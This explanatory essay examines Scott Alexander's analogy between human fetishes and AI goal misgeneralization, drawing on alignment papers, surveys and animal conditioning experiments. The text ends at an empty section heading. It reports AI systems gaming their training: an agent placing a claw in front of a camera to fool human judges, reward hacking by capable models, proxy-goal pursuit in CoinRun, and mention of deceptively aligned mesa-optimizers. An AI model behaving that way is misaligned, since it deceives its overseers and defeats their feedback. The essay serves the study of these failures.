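# Scott Alexander's analogy between fetishes and misaligned AI goals

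## What problem in AI is the fetish analogy about?

In his blog post "What Can Fetish Research Tell Us About AI?" (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander compared human fetishes with the unintended goals that an AI system can pick up in training. He suggested that both arise when a learner draws the wrong general lesson from the feedback it gets. He was half joking. The podcast version (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 30 August 2023) begins "Epistemic status: Ha ha, only serious", and in the post Alexander offered the idea as a "fake answer" to anyone who wonders why people study fetishes when AI may be about to remake the world, but he thought it had "just enough truth to be worth thinking about".

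Alexander uses "fetish" more broadly than clinicians do, to mean a strong sexual interest in an object, material, body part or activity that is not itself part of procreative sex.

### Two ways for training to go wrong

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. This is difficult partly because nobody writes those goals into the system. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains that developers choose an objective and a learning algorithm instead of programming a model's parameters one by one. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters until the model does well on that objective.

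In reinforcement learning, the objective takes the form of a reward signal. The system, usually called an agent, acts, and a program or a human judge gives it a score. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that whatever the agent did, thought or attended to before a high score becomes more likely. After millions of rounds the agent may perform very well, but the developers have only shown that it behaves well in the situations they scored. They have not identified a goal inside it, and it may not have one. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because a person designed it to, even though the cap itself has no goal.

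Sometimes the feedback itself rewards the wrong thing, which is called reward misspecification. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a well-known case in which researchers used human feedback to train an agent to grab a ball with a claw. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grasp, so the human judges rewarded it.

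Goal misgeneralization is a different failure, in which the feedback is correct but the model still "behaves as though it is optimizing an unintended goal" (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022, *Goal Misgeneralization*). Under the paper's fuller definition, a model tested in a new situation must still have the abilities it would need for the intended goal, but its behaviour must fit some other goal and not the intended one. An agent that gets stuck in a corner or acts at random doesn't qualify, because it has lost those abilities too. The definition doesn't require the model to have desires or to represent a goal internally.

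Correct feedback can produce the wrong goal when two settings of a model's parameters both score well on the training data but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The training algorithm can't use the scores to choose between them. Which setting it reaches depends on chance, such as the random values the parameters start from, and on the learner's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to pick up some patterns more readily than others. Shah and colleagues describe such feedback as underspecified rather than incorrect. The problem usually appears after a distribution shift, when the learner meets situations unlike those it was trained on.

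A footnote in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for telling the two failures apart. An agent that exploits a misspecified reward scores high on that reward, while an agent whose goal has misgeneralized scores badly on the reward it was trained with.

The test only works if one knows what the reward was. Shah and colleagues left open the case of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Its training may have covered mostly innocent questions, so that it learned to be informative in general when OpenAI wanted it to be informative within limits. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have preferred such advice, in which case the feedback was at fault. Classifying a human desire in the same way is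 harder because nobody kept a record of the feedback.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues provided the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple platform game whose levels are generated by a program, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. The agent sees only the pixels on the screen. It starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps.

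This reward was correct, since the agent received it for getting the coin and for nothing else. But on every training level, going to the right-hand end earned the same reward as going for the coin. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

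The agent may not have ignored the coin entirely. Langosco and colleagues found that it missed the coin a little less often than an agent that hit it only by accident would. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, their agent earned almost the same reward after they made the coin invisible, which suggests that it reached the coin only by accident.

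The agent might have been heading for the wall that the coin had always been next to, rather than simply going right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept going right. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. So although the agent was trained on a correct reward, its behavior and its critic had ended up with different stand-ins for the coin.

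Two other experiments in the same paper concern which proxy a learner picks up, which matters a good deal for Alexander's comparison. In one, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour over shape, although the training had favoured neither. In the other, the agent earned its reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training. When the researchers made keys outnumber chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Langosco and colleagues expect learners to settle on proxies like these because the proxies are simpler than the intended goal or occur more often.

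The CoinRun failure is easy to repair. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and more variety helped further. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up on the same game, reported an agent that acquired the intended goal by continuing to learn on the altered levels, with no information about reward there. The first remedy requires someone to know to vary the coin's position, which is obvious in a game. For a system at work in the world, Shah and colleagues regard anticipating all the relevant kinds of variety as a core difficulty.

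None of this shows how common the problem is. Many of the published examples were built to produce the failure, as Shah and colleagues say of their own, but they also describe a failure that nobody designed. An agent had trained alongside an expert partner that visited coloured spheres in the correct order. When it was later paired with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, it kept following that partner and losing points, even though it could observe its past reward.

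The CoinRun agent, a small network that played an arcade game, is now mainly of historical interest, but the concept of goal misgeneralisation is still in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation" as two ways a model can become misaligned. It describes the second as a model drawing "incorrect general lessons from its training data" and still uses the coin as its example.

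### Natural selection as the trainer

People worried about such failures well before anyone had produced one in the laboratory, and they used biology to explain why. Langosco and colleagues trace the public discussion, including the comparison to evolution, back to at least 2016. Alexander took up the version from Hubinger and colleagues.

In this evolution analogy, natural selection plays the role of the training algorithm. To a first approximation, it selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the success of their genes in later generations, including copies carried by relatives. Most organisms follow inherited rules of behaviour, but humans also plan, searching through possible actions for ones that serve their goals. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned system that searches in this way a mesa-optimizer, and they point out that its goals need not match the criterion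 that shaped it. People care about food, company and mating, but they tend not to care how common their gene variants are in the population. When they pursue their own goals in new ways, for instance by deciding not to have children, they can do very badly by the standard of genetic fitness.

This is the standard picture of inner misalignment, in which the learner ends up with a goal other than the one it was trained for. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the term for learners that plan, while Shah and colleagues apply it to any goal misgeneralization, whether or not the learner plans. An agent can run past a coin without planning, and Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate a mesa-optimizer.

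Hubinger and colleagues argue that selection produced stand-ins for fitness, rather than a desire for fitness itself, because stand-ins require less computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation. In the ancestral environment, pain, hunger and lust tracked survival and reproduction well enough to serve as stand-ins.

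Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy "to live up to intense scrutiny". They present it as an evocative illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof. Others have used it to argue that training an AI for some goal gives little reason to expect the AI to pursue that goal. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes this argument, starting with its first premise.

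Alexander had already explained the idea in Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), with contraception and pornography as the classic case. He added an imaginary robot that is rewarded whenever strawberries land in a metal bucket. The robot is trained only in sunshine and learns to throw strawberries at the brightest thing around, so in the evening it throws them at a streetlight.

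### New options and wrong lessons

The 2023 post starts with the same two human examples, contraception and pornography, and then sets them aside. Evolution gave people a desire for sex, which in the ancestral environment was a good proxy for having children. Then people became smart enough to invent contraception, which let them have sex without having children. Alexander thinks this is a big part of why the average number of children per couple has fallen, by his figures, from more than eight in pioneer times to about 1.5 in rich countries today. Pornography similarly gives people some of what they seek in sex without a partner. Alexander is less sure about its effect on birth rates, because people still debate whether it keeps anyone from forming relationships.

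In both cases the desire is ordinary, but the world has changed. Technology added an option that satisfies the desire but defeats its biological function, much as the streetlight was a new option in the strawberry field that evening.

Fetishes do not fit that description, because the desire itself has settled on something that cannot lead to conception, and often that thing is not new. Alexander notes that feet existed in the ancestral environment too, so one cannot "trivially blame this on the shift from training to deployment". His list of fetishes also includes latex and cartoon animals, which no early human encountered, but new technology cannot be the whole explanation if some of the objects have always existed. He suggests instead that the genome can only encode hints about what a person should find attractive, and that the developing brain sometimes generalizes from them in an unexpected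 direction.

The coin experiment falls somewhere between Alexander's two kinds of failure. As with contraception, nothing looked wrong until the environment changed. Shah and colleagues build this into their account, which describes good performance in training and bad performance in novel situations. A foot fetish needs no such change, but it shares an earlier step with the coin experiment, in which the feedback fits several targets and the learner settles on one of them. Alexander's picture also allows for chance in that step. Similar hints leave most people with interests centred close to procreative sex and a minority with interests centred elsewhere, just as the same training data can yield θ₁ in one run and θ₂ in another.

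By 2023, Alexander thought this second kind of failure was the more relevant worry. He called contraception and pornography "boring examples" that belonged to the concerns of about 2015, when people feared that an AI would seize control of its own reward. He thought developers might be able to avoid such problems. Natural selection worked on animals without language, so it had to use a bodily sensation as a proxy for reproduction. Developers could name the goal itself, because even the language models of 2023 could understand complicated concepts. It was still unclear how a system would generalize from its training, so he wrote that "2023 alignment concerns are more about failed generalization".

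This account of where the danger lay understated the older problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at "reward hacking", which means finding loopholes that score well without doing what the developers wanted. They also cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in their feedback. Developers can now state a goal in words, but rewarding the right thing still isn't easy.

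The argument from language also has a gap, which Alexander had pointed out a year earlier. In the 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, he observed that he knows why evolution gave him a sex drive, but that knowing this does not make him want what the drive was for. Similarly, a model could understand exactly what its developers mean by a goal and still learn a different one in training. The case for worrying about generalization is therefore stronger than his remark about language suggests.

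## How does Alexander get from the genome to fetishes, and from fetishes to AI?

Alexander starts from the point that the genome can't directly specify attraction to women or to men, because it contains no concept of either. It is a long string of nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA, which cells use as instructions for building proteins. The brain forms the concept "woman" during childhood, as a pattern of neural connections. Alexander supposes that some nucleotides are meant to refer to that pattern once it exists, but they are linked to it only through a lot of error-prone biochemistry.

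Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, had described the same difficulty in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose developers want an AI that values trees. The trained network will have some concept of a tree, but nobody can write a program in advance to find it, because nobody knows where in the network it will form. Turner argues that the genome likewise can't encode a way to find a concept in a brain that has yet to learn it.

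Turner argues that the genome can't rely on a concept forming in roughly the same place in every brain, because people born blind develop very different functional areas. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in them, and they would lack any concern for others that the circuit was supposed to produce. But the genome can reach the senses, because the nerves from the eye arrive at predictable places. It could wire up a crude face detector there and attach a reward to it.

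So the genome can encode only a rough guide to what the developing brain should find attractive, which Alexander calls the evolutionary message. He guesses that in men it consists of a few simple features, such as curves and smooth skin, "plus something that somehow picks out the concept of 'woman'". But the genome was supposed to be unable to specify that concept, and he doesn't explain how the message can include it.

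A commenter on Turner's post suggested an answer called proxy matching. An inborn detector only has to pick out roughly the right thing early on, and then the learned concept takes over. A newly hatched chick follows any large object that keeps moving nearby, which is nearly always a parent, but it can also attach to a human or a glider. The commenter thought sexual attraction works similarly. Another commenter thought Turner had exaggerated the problem. Animals had circuits for hunger, danger and mating long before they had a cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from those circuits, so its concepts form already connected to them. Turner agreed that some of this probably happens but knew of no evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts.

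### From hints to a category

Alexander assumes the genome's message works through arousal. Certain features arouse a person, and the arousal acts as a reward signal. The brain then has to work out what the rewarded cases have in common, and Alexander thinks it does this in the same way that it forms any other category. Categories have centres, and a sparrow is closer to the centre of "bird" than an ostrich is. For most people, procreative sex is close to the centre of the category of what is attractive. For some, it is in the category but away from the centre, and for a few it is outside the category.

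His latex example contains all the steps. Young and healthy partners were more likely to have successful pregnancies, especially in the dangerous ancestral environment. Smooth skin is a simple sign of both youth and health, so the genome's message might include a preference for it. A brain that follows this hint will be aroused by smooth-skinned people. But the early evidence fits both "smooth-skinned people" and "smooth, shiny surfaces", so the brain could learn either. Latex is smoother than any skin, which makes it what biologists call a superstimulus, an artificial object that triggers a stronger response than the natural one. Alexander suggests that if someone sees latex at the right time and in the right situation, it can overwhelm the rest of the message.

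For an attraction to smooth skin to extend to latex, something in the brain must respond to smoothness before the person has learned what smoothness is a sign of. Steve Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, later proposed mechanisms of this general kind in *Neuroscience of human sexual attraction triggers*. He thinks the superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem, has inborn visual detectors for things like snakes and spiders, and that similar detectors could feed directly into sexual attraction. He expects such mechanisms to be convoluted and to misfire. He presents the proposal as speculation and doesn't discuss latex.

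Alexander suggests that foot fetishes could arise because the brain's map of the body places the feet next to the genitals, so a genetic instruction with a slightly wrong "address" could point to the feet instead. He also suggests that someone whose first crush is on an appealing cartoon animal might, in rare cases, conclude that the animal part was what mattered. He calls all of his stories about fetishes "zero-evidence just-so-story speculations" and offers them only to illustrate the kind of process he has in mind.

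Alexander defended the general idea in *Highlights From The Comments On Fetishes*. Byrnes had suggested a simpler theory, that physiological arousal from any source can contribute to sexual arousal. Alexander answered that this "proves too much", since stubbed toes and hot stoves are very physiologically arousing and almost nobody has a fetish for them. He added that it fails to predict fetishes for latex and cartoon animals, which aren't physiologically arousing. He still thought that fetishes come from "things that are like sex along some axis".

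That formula has the opposite weakness. Almost anything resembles sex in some way, so the theory can fit nearly any fetish after someone reports it. To predict which fetishes exist, Alexander would need to know which features the message contains, and he mostly infers those from the fetishes.

Another commenter objected that many common attractions, such as lingerie, also have little to do with intercourse, so it makes no sense to treat only the rarer ones as misfires. Alexander accepted that things close to sex can become attractive by association, but he thought association didn't explain why something remote from sex can matter more to a person than sex itself.

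### Moral theories that fit the same evidence

Alexander takes the idea that one body of evidence supports several categories from his 2018 essay *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, which applies it to happiness and morality. Children receive something like labelled data about right and wrong. They see a murder on television, their parents tell them it was bad, and the other characters hate and punish the murderer. Philosophers try to state the rule behind such cases. Utilitarians, Kantians and believers in divine command agree that murder is wrong, but their theories give very different answers about extreme or unfamiliar situations, such as those that powerful future technologies might create.

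In the fetish post, Alexander says that the choice between such theories depends on a "mysterious intellectual preference" for one way of generalizing over another. He thinks fetishes depend on a similar preference. If people understood the laws of generalization, a fetish might look like a reasonable mistake for a careful learner who preferred simple explanations.

The moral case supports only half of the comparison, though. It shows that familiar examples can fit more than one rule, but not that anyone has drawn the wrong one, because philosophers disagree about which theory is right. Alexander can call a fetish a mistake only because he measures attraction against its biological function, reproduction. Someone with a fetish need not share that standard, and calling the interest a misgeneralization doesn't imply that it is harmful or unhealthy.

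### A wrong address or a wrong lesson

Alexander groups his examples together as failed generalization, but they seem to contain both reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization.

The foot story resembles reward misspecification. If the genome specifies the wrong target, or development corrupts the instruction, the brain receives arousal for the wrong thing and learns exactly what that arousal teaches it. The genome's instruction could be correct, though, with the error arising during development.

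The cartoon-animal story looks more like goal misgeneralization, in which the feedback is sound but the learner draws the wrong lesson from it. The character's human traits correctly fit the message, but the brain attaches the arousal to the wrong traits.

Latex may involve both goal misgeneralization and reward misspecification. As long as the learner has seen only smooth-skinned people, the feedback is correct but fits two categories, as in goal misgeneralization. But if latex itself sets off the inborn response, and does so more strongly than skin, the reward signal favours the wrong thing. By Langosco and colleagues' test, that is reward misspecification, because the learner still scores high on its own reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two failures can occur together.

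An experiment by Shah and colleagues comes closer to Alexander's picture of shifted centres than the coin example does. Their agent had to collect apples in a simple grid while monsters chased it. It could pick up shields for protection but was never rewarded for doing so. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were around for almost all of them, so concentrating on shields made sense. When the researchers extended the episodes to 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still collected some apples, so its goal lay partway between the intended one and a pure preference for shields, much as Alexander thinks most people with a fetish still respond to procreative sex.

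The standard account of goal misgeneralization involves a distribution shift, in this case the longer episodes. Alexander says fetishes can arise without one, since feet are as old as humanity. Feet, however, are his example of a wrong address. Latex and cartoon animals look more like misgeneralization, but both are modern inventions. So none of the three is a clean case of correct feedback producing a wrong goal in an unchanged environment.

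Alexander could still be right, because in Shah and colleagues' general framework a shift makes misgeneralization more likely but isn't strictly required. They also describe an agent that never stopped training. It earned reward by chopping down trees, and as it became more skilled it destroyed most of the forest, which put it in a situation its earlier experience hadn't covered. A child's situation also changes as the child grows up, with or without new technology. This kind of shift probably suits Alexander's argument best, although he doesn't make the point himself.

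### What Alexander hoped AI researchers could learn

Alexander first considers whether developers could copy the genome's method of passing on goals. He decides that they probably shouldn't, because the method seems very unreliable and developers have more direct ways to train a system.

He is more interested in how the method works at all. If the genome can pick out a learned concept inside a brain, perhaps evolution has in some sense "solved the interpretability problem". Interpretability researchers try to work out what the internal parts of a trained network represent, and a biological solution might suggest a technical one.

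Whether there is anything to find depends on the dispute over Turner's post. Turner set out three possibilities: the genome solves the problem in a way AI researchers could copy, it solves it in a way they can't, or it can't directly access most learned concepts. Turner favours the third, and thinks that either it or the first would matter enormously for alignment. If the genome relies mostly on crude detectors, it never accesses the brain's concepts, but only rewards a few sensations early on, and concepts form around them. Developers might learn something from that about shaping a network's goals, but it would help them much less in interpreting a network that is already trained.

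Alexander's second suggestion concerns differences between people. If roughly the same message leads one person to the usual category and another to a fetish, comparing the two might reveal what governs generalization. This would work only if the difference has a systematic cause. If fetishes come mostly from the biological equivalent of a network's random starting parameters, comparing people would show little except that chance matters.

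The only systematic cause Alexander proposes is autism. He believes that autistic people have more fetishes on average, and he wonders whether thinking that focuses on local detail makes unusual generalizations more likely. If so, a training parameter might have a similar effect in AI, and researchers could adjust it to see whether a model's categories became more accurate or more consistent. He doesn't say what the parameter might be. An experimenter would have to find a setting that changes how much weight a network gives to local detail, then test it on data that several categories fit equally well. Alexander calls this research potentially fruitful, but he expects most of the interesting results to come from newer AI systems and says only that human fetishes offer "more than zero useful information".

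### Why early experiences might last

The original post says little about why a mistaken category would survive years of contrary experience. Alexander addressed this in a short follow-up, *More Thoughts On Critical Windows*. A critical window is a period of development when experience has unusually lasting effects. His example is a cousin who bit into a cherry tomato as a small child, was upset when it burst in his mouth, and still won't eat tomatoes in his thirties.

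Alexander calls this a trapped prior, a belief or reaction so strong that it colours new experience and resists correction. Someone with a severe fear of dogs may spend an hour with a calm, friendly dog and be terrified throughout, so the hour becomes one more bad experience with dogs. Trapped priors can form at any age, as trauma can, so Alexander needed another explanation for why so many of the examples come from childhood.

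Alexander draws on the learning rate, which controls how far an AI training algorithm moves a network's parameters at each step. In the simplest method, the new parameters are w − ηg, where w is the old parameters, g is the direction in which error rises fastest, and η is the learning rate. Developers usually lower η as training goes on. Alexander compares this to a search for the highest point on Earth, which should begin with jumps of hundreds of miles and end with steps of a few feet near the summit of Everest. He suggests that children have a high learning rate, so one bad tomato can have a large effect on them. Adults make smaller updates, so they can't easily undo that effect.

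These two explanations make different predictions. Someone with a low learning rate interprets a pleasant tomato correctly but changes only a little, so enough pleasant tomatoes should eventually correct the mistake. Someone with a trapped prior experiences the pleasant tomato as unpleasant, and more of them may make the mistake worse. The first explanation also has a problem, because a child who makes large updates should be able to jump out of a bad position as easily as into it. The mistake will therefore last only if little contrary evidence arrives before the learning rate falls.

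Learning rate and temperature are different quantities, though Alexander writes that the learning rate is "also called 'temperature'". Temperature comes from simulated annealing, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal. The algorithm proposes random changes, and the temperature controls how often it accepts one that makes the solution worse. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) recounts how some researchers apply a similar idea to neural networks. They define a temperature proportional to η/B, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size, the number of examples used for each step. Halving the batch size doubles this temperature without changing the learning rate.

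Alexander's tomato story depends on a high learning rate, which means that one event has a large effect. A high temperature, by contrast, means that development is noisy, so two children could have the same experience and end up with different preferences.

His description of a training run is roughly right, but developers often raise the learning rate gradually at the start, and they don't always lower it steadily afterwards. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares runs whose rate falls continuously with runs whose rate falls only in a final phase, which can be as short as the last tenth of training.

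Experiments on neural networks give the learning-rate idea partial support. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained an image classifier on blurred pictures and then on 160 rounds of clear ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 rounds, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times as high as normal. The pattern resembled the loss of vision in kittens that had one eye covered from birth. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment and found that resetting the learning rate to its original value after the blur removed most of the damage.

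But a falling learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Achille and colleagues found a critical period even when they held the rate constant. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, reached a similar conclusion by training speech-recognition models on one language and then switching them to another, deliberately leaving out the usual late fall in the learning rate. The models lost the first language completely by ordinary measures, yet they later relearned it in about 14% fewer steps than models never trained on it. Traces of the first language were mainly in the lowest layers, which process basic features of sound. Plantinga and colleagues think these layers resist change because everything the network learns later depends on them.

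This fits poorly with Alexander's use of the idea. In both sets of experiments, the lasting effects were mostly on low-level features. When Achille and colleagues turned the pictures upside down or scrambled the labels, their network recovered quickly once they corrected the problem. If brains behave the same way, a preference for something as complex as a cartoon animal should be fairly easy to overwrite. Smoothness might be a better candidate for a lasting early effect because it is a simpler visual feature.

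Alexander admits that his theory doesn't explain why some events have a lasting effect and others don't. As a child he thought he was about to be swept out to sea and drown, but he got over it and likes beaches as much as anyone. If large updates were all that mattered, that day should have affected him more than a tomato affected his cousin. Most people also see cartoon animals in childhood without developing a sexual interest in them. He writes that such events are "still pretty mysterious" even with a theory of why they cluster in childhood.

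## Do fetishes form the way the argument needs?

Alexander's explanation of why early experiences have lasting effects matters only if those experiences help cause fetishes. The comparison with AI also requires those experiences to act as feedback, with people learning a fetish from what they found rewarding. Trying to create such preferences in people would be unethical, as Larva and Rantala (2024) point out in *An Evolutionary Psychological Approach Toward BDSM Interest and Behavior*, their review of research on bondage, dominance and sadomasochism (BDSM). Most of the evidence therefore comes from surveys of adults and experiments on animals.

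### A test with younger siblings

Enquist, Aronsson and colleagues (2011), in *Exposure to mother's pregnancy and lactation in infancy*, found a way to study early exposure without an experiment. A child who gets a younger sibling usually sees the mother pregnant and breastfeeding, while an only child or youngest child sees much less of this. If sexual imprinting occurs in humans, meaning that early exposure has a lasting effect on adult sexual preferences, then adults attracted to pregnant or breastfeeding women should tend to have younger siblings.

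According to Fatherly's *Laws of Attraction*, the researchers recruited 2,082 people from online groups for these interests and asked for the age and sex of each sibling. The respondents had many more younger siblings than older ones, though chance would predict about equal numbers. Women attracted to pregnant women showed the same pattern. In Larva and Rantala's summary, the interest was more common in men whose mothers had been pregnant when the men were between 18 months and five years old, which may hint at a sensitive period.

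Alexander liked the study but doubted the conclusion. In *A Critical Period For Lactation Fetishes*, a 2019 post on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, he pointed out that his readers were also more likely to have younger siblings than older ones. He attributed this to greater intellectual curiosity in first-born children. The same trait might make people more open about a fetish, or more willing to join an online group for it.

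His 2019 reader survey had asked about fetishes, so he could check. He looked at lactation and diapers, where exposure should depend on having a baby in the house, and used latex, feet, bondage, masochism and furries (an interest in human-like animals) as controls. He reports "more older than younger siblings" for every fetish, meaning that more of the respondents were themselves older siblings. Enquist and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. In Alexander's survey, the difference was significant only for lactation (p = 0.01).

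That result is weaker support for the imprinting theory than it looks, because Alexander made seven comparisons. If there were no real effects and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong would be 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7%. The theory predicted the lactation result in advance, so it is better evidence than the same result in an arbitrary comparison would be. But the theory also predicted a difference for diapers, and that difference wasn't significant.

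Alexander then compared people who had a sibling less than five years younger with people who had no siblings. If a younger sibling causes the interest, only children should have it less often. If an older sibling suppresses it, the two groups should look alike, and they did. He concluded that this "casts doubt on any simple critical window theory of fetishes". That is fair, although a comparison like this can easily miss a small effect, and a baby in the house is a crude measure of what a child noticed. His birth-order theory also doesn't explain why the mother's pregnancy should matter most at a particular age, though many siblings are born about that far apart anyway.

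If Enquist and colleagues are right, their result would fit Alexander's later argument fairly well. On their account, a child learns what a mate should look like from a sound example, its mother, but mistakes a temporary state of hers for a permanent feature.

### Gwern's prediction

By 2023 Alexander was more willing to believe that early exposure could cause fetishes, and had suggested that childhood spanking might lead to an adult interest in spanking. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, pointed out that Western parents spank their children far less than they did a century ago. If Alexander was right, the adult interest should have fallen too, with a lag of 20 to 30 years.

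Aella, who runs large online surveys of sexual interests, found that people who reported being spanked as children also rated spanking as more erotic. The simplest explanation is that the spanking caused the interest. In *Highlights From The Comments On Fetishes*, Alexander listed several others. The causation might run the other way. Parents with the interest might spank more and also pass on a genetic tendency towards it. Or parents might spank eldest children more, and eldest children might have more fetishes. He found none of these as convincing as the simplest explanation. Another possibility, which he didn't mention, is that adults with the interest may be more likely to remember being spanked.

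Aella's answer to Gwern's actual question was less favourable to the theory. People with the interest were no older on average than people without it, even though older people grew up when spanking was more common. Alexander accepted that this could count against the theory, but he thought fetishes of all kinds used to be rarer, which might hide the decline. He also predicted that some people would acquire the interest from pornography or just from thinking about it. These two allowances make it hard to say what trend would refute the theory.

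In 2019, Alexander used birth order to explain away a link between childhood exposure and an adult interest. Four years later, birth order was again a possible explanation for such a link, but he set it aside with little argument. Both findings are correlations among people who chose to answer an online survey, and the spanking data are no easier to interpret than the 2019 data.

Research on childhood abuse and adult BDSM doesn't settle the matter either. Larva and Rantala count at least three quantitative studies that found a correlation. But a nationally representative Australian survey found no significant link with sexual abuse or coercion before age 16, and another study found no such link with physical abuse. The Australian survey probably deserves the most weight because its sample was representative, although it did not cover early childhood separately.

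### Jackets, cloth and foster mothers

Animal experiments come closer to showing that feedback can create an unusual preference. In *Somatosensory conditioning of sexual arousal and copulatory behavior in the male rat* (2013), researchers gave male rats their first mating experiences either with or without a small jacket on, then tested half of each group with the jacket and half without it. Rats that first wore the jacket during the test mated normally, so the jacket itself didn't hinder mating. But when rats that had learned to mate in the jacket were tested without it, significantly fewer mated successfully, and those that did took longer. In a second experiment, rats that had worn the jacket only with unreceptive females were slower to mate when wearing it.

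The paper's subtitle calls this "a model of fetish development", but the jacket was part of the situation, and the rats were still pursuing females. Quintana (2022), in *Hearing, touching, and multisensory integration during mate choice*, describes experiments closer to Alexander's case, because the partners wore the jackets. After 14 training sessions, males preferred a female in a jacket to one without. Males that received naloxone, a drug that blocks the brain's opioids, before each session came to prefer females without jackets. This supports an important step in Alexander's account, since exposure to the jacket wasn't enough unless the males found the experience rewarding.

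Male Japanese quail can go further and treat an object as a mate. In *Conditioning copulatory behavior to an artificial object*, Domjan, Huber-McDonald and Holloway (1992) gave males 15 to 20 sessions with an object and a chance to mate with a live female. For some birds, terrycloth always covered the whole object. For others, the object began with a hen's preserved head and neck, and as Quintana explains, the researchers gradually covered it until no quail features were visible. When both groups then met the fully covered object, the birds that had seen it change spent more time near it and tried to mate with it more often.

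This is the closest laboratory parallel to Alexander's latex story. The quail first responded to features they naturally find attractive, then gradually came to respond to something that had none of them. But the researchers arranged the steps and rewarded the birds along the way, which is more help than a person with a latex fetish probably had.

The type of cue mattered as well. In *An animal model of fetishism*, Köksal, Domjan and colleagues (2004) stopped providing the female and watched how long the males kept responding to the cloth object. Only males that had mated with the object persisted. A light never had this effect, and neither did the object when the reward was food. Quail apparently do not attach sexual interest to every cue that precedes a reward, much as Langosco and colleagues' maze agent followed colour over shape.

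Köksal and colleagues suggest that the behaviour maintains itself. In *Compulsive Conditioned Sexual Responding of Male Japanese Quail in Extinction* (2021), 21 of 57 males mated with the object and the other 36 only approached it. After the training ended, those among the 21 with no female in their home cage mated with the object more and more often. Those with a female showed no such increase, but they did not lose interest in the object either. The paper proposes that mating with the object partly satisfies the drive, which may keep the habit going.

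The quail were old enough to mate when they learned the preference, and it lasted because acting on it was itself rewarding. If something similar happens in people, Alexander may not need to assume a high learning rate in childhood. The preference may also not have been a mistake by his standard. In *Sexual Fetishism in a Quail (Coturnix japonica) Model System*, about half the males learned to mate with the object. They were slower and less efficient at mating with a live female while the object was present, but they fertilized a greater proportion of her eggs than the other males did.

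Sheep and goats provide better evidence that early life has a lasting effect. Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues (1998), in *Mothers determine sexual preferences*, gave lambs to goat mothers and kids to sheep. The bond with the foster mother shaped later sexual preferences in both sexes, but much more strongly in males. In a follow-up, *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001), cross-fostered animals spent three years exclusively among their own species. The females came to prefer their own kind as mates within one or two years, while the males' preferences hardly changed.

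This weakens the doubt that the experiments on artificial networks raised about whether early experience could fix a complex preference. A preference for goats is not a low-level feature, and in male sheep it survived years of contrary experience. But the lamb learned correctly from a misleading example the researchers gave it, rather than drawing the wrong lesson from good examples.

Alexander treats arousal as the reward signal but places many of the decisive experiences in childhood. Larva and Rantala argue that these belong to separate processes, conditioning and imprinting. In conditioning, an animal associates a cue with sexual reward, and they know of no documented sensitive period for this in humans. Imprinting happens early in life, but it works through caregivers and needs no sexual stimulus. An early encounter with latex or a cartoon animal doesn't fit either process very well.

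### Smaller effects in people

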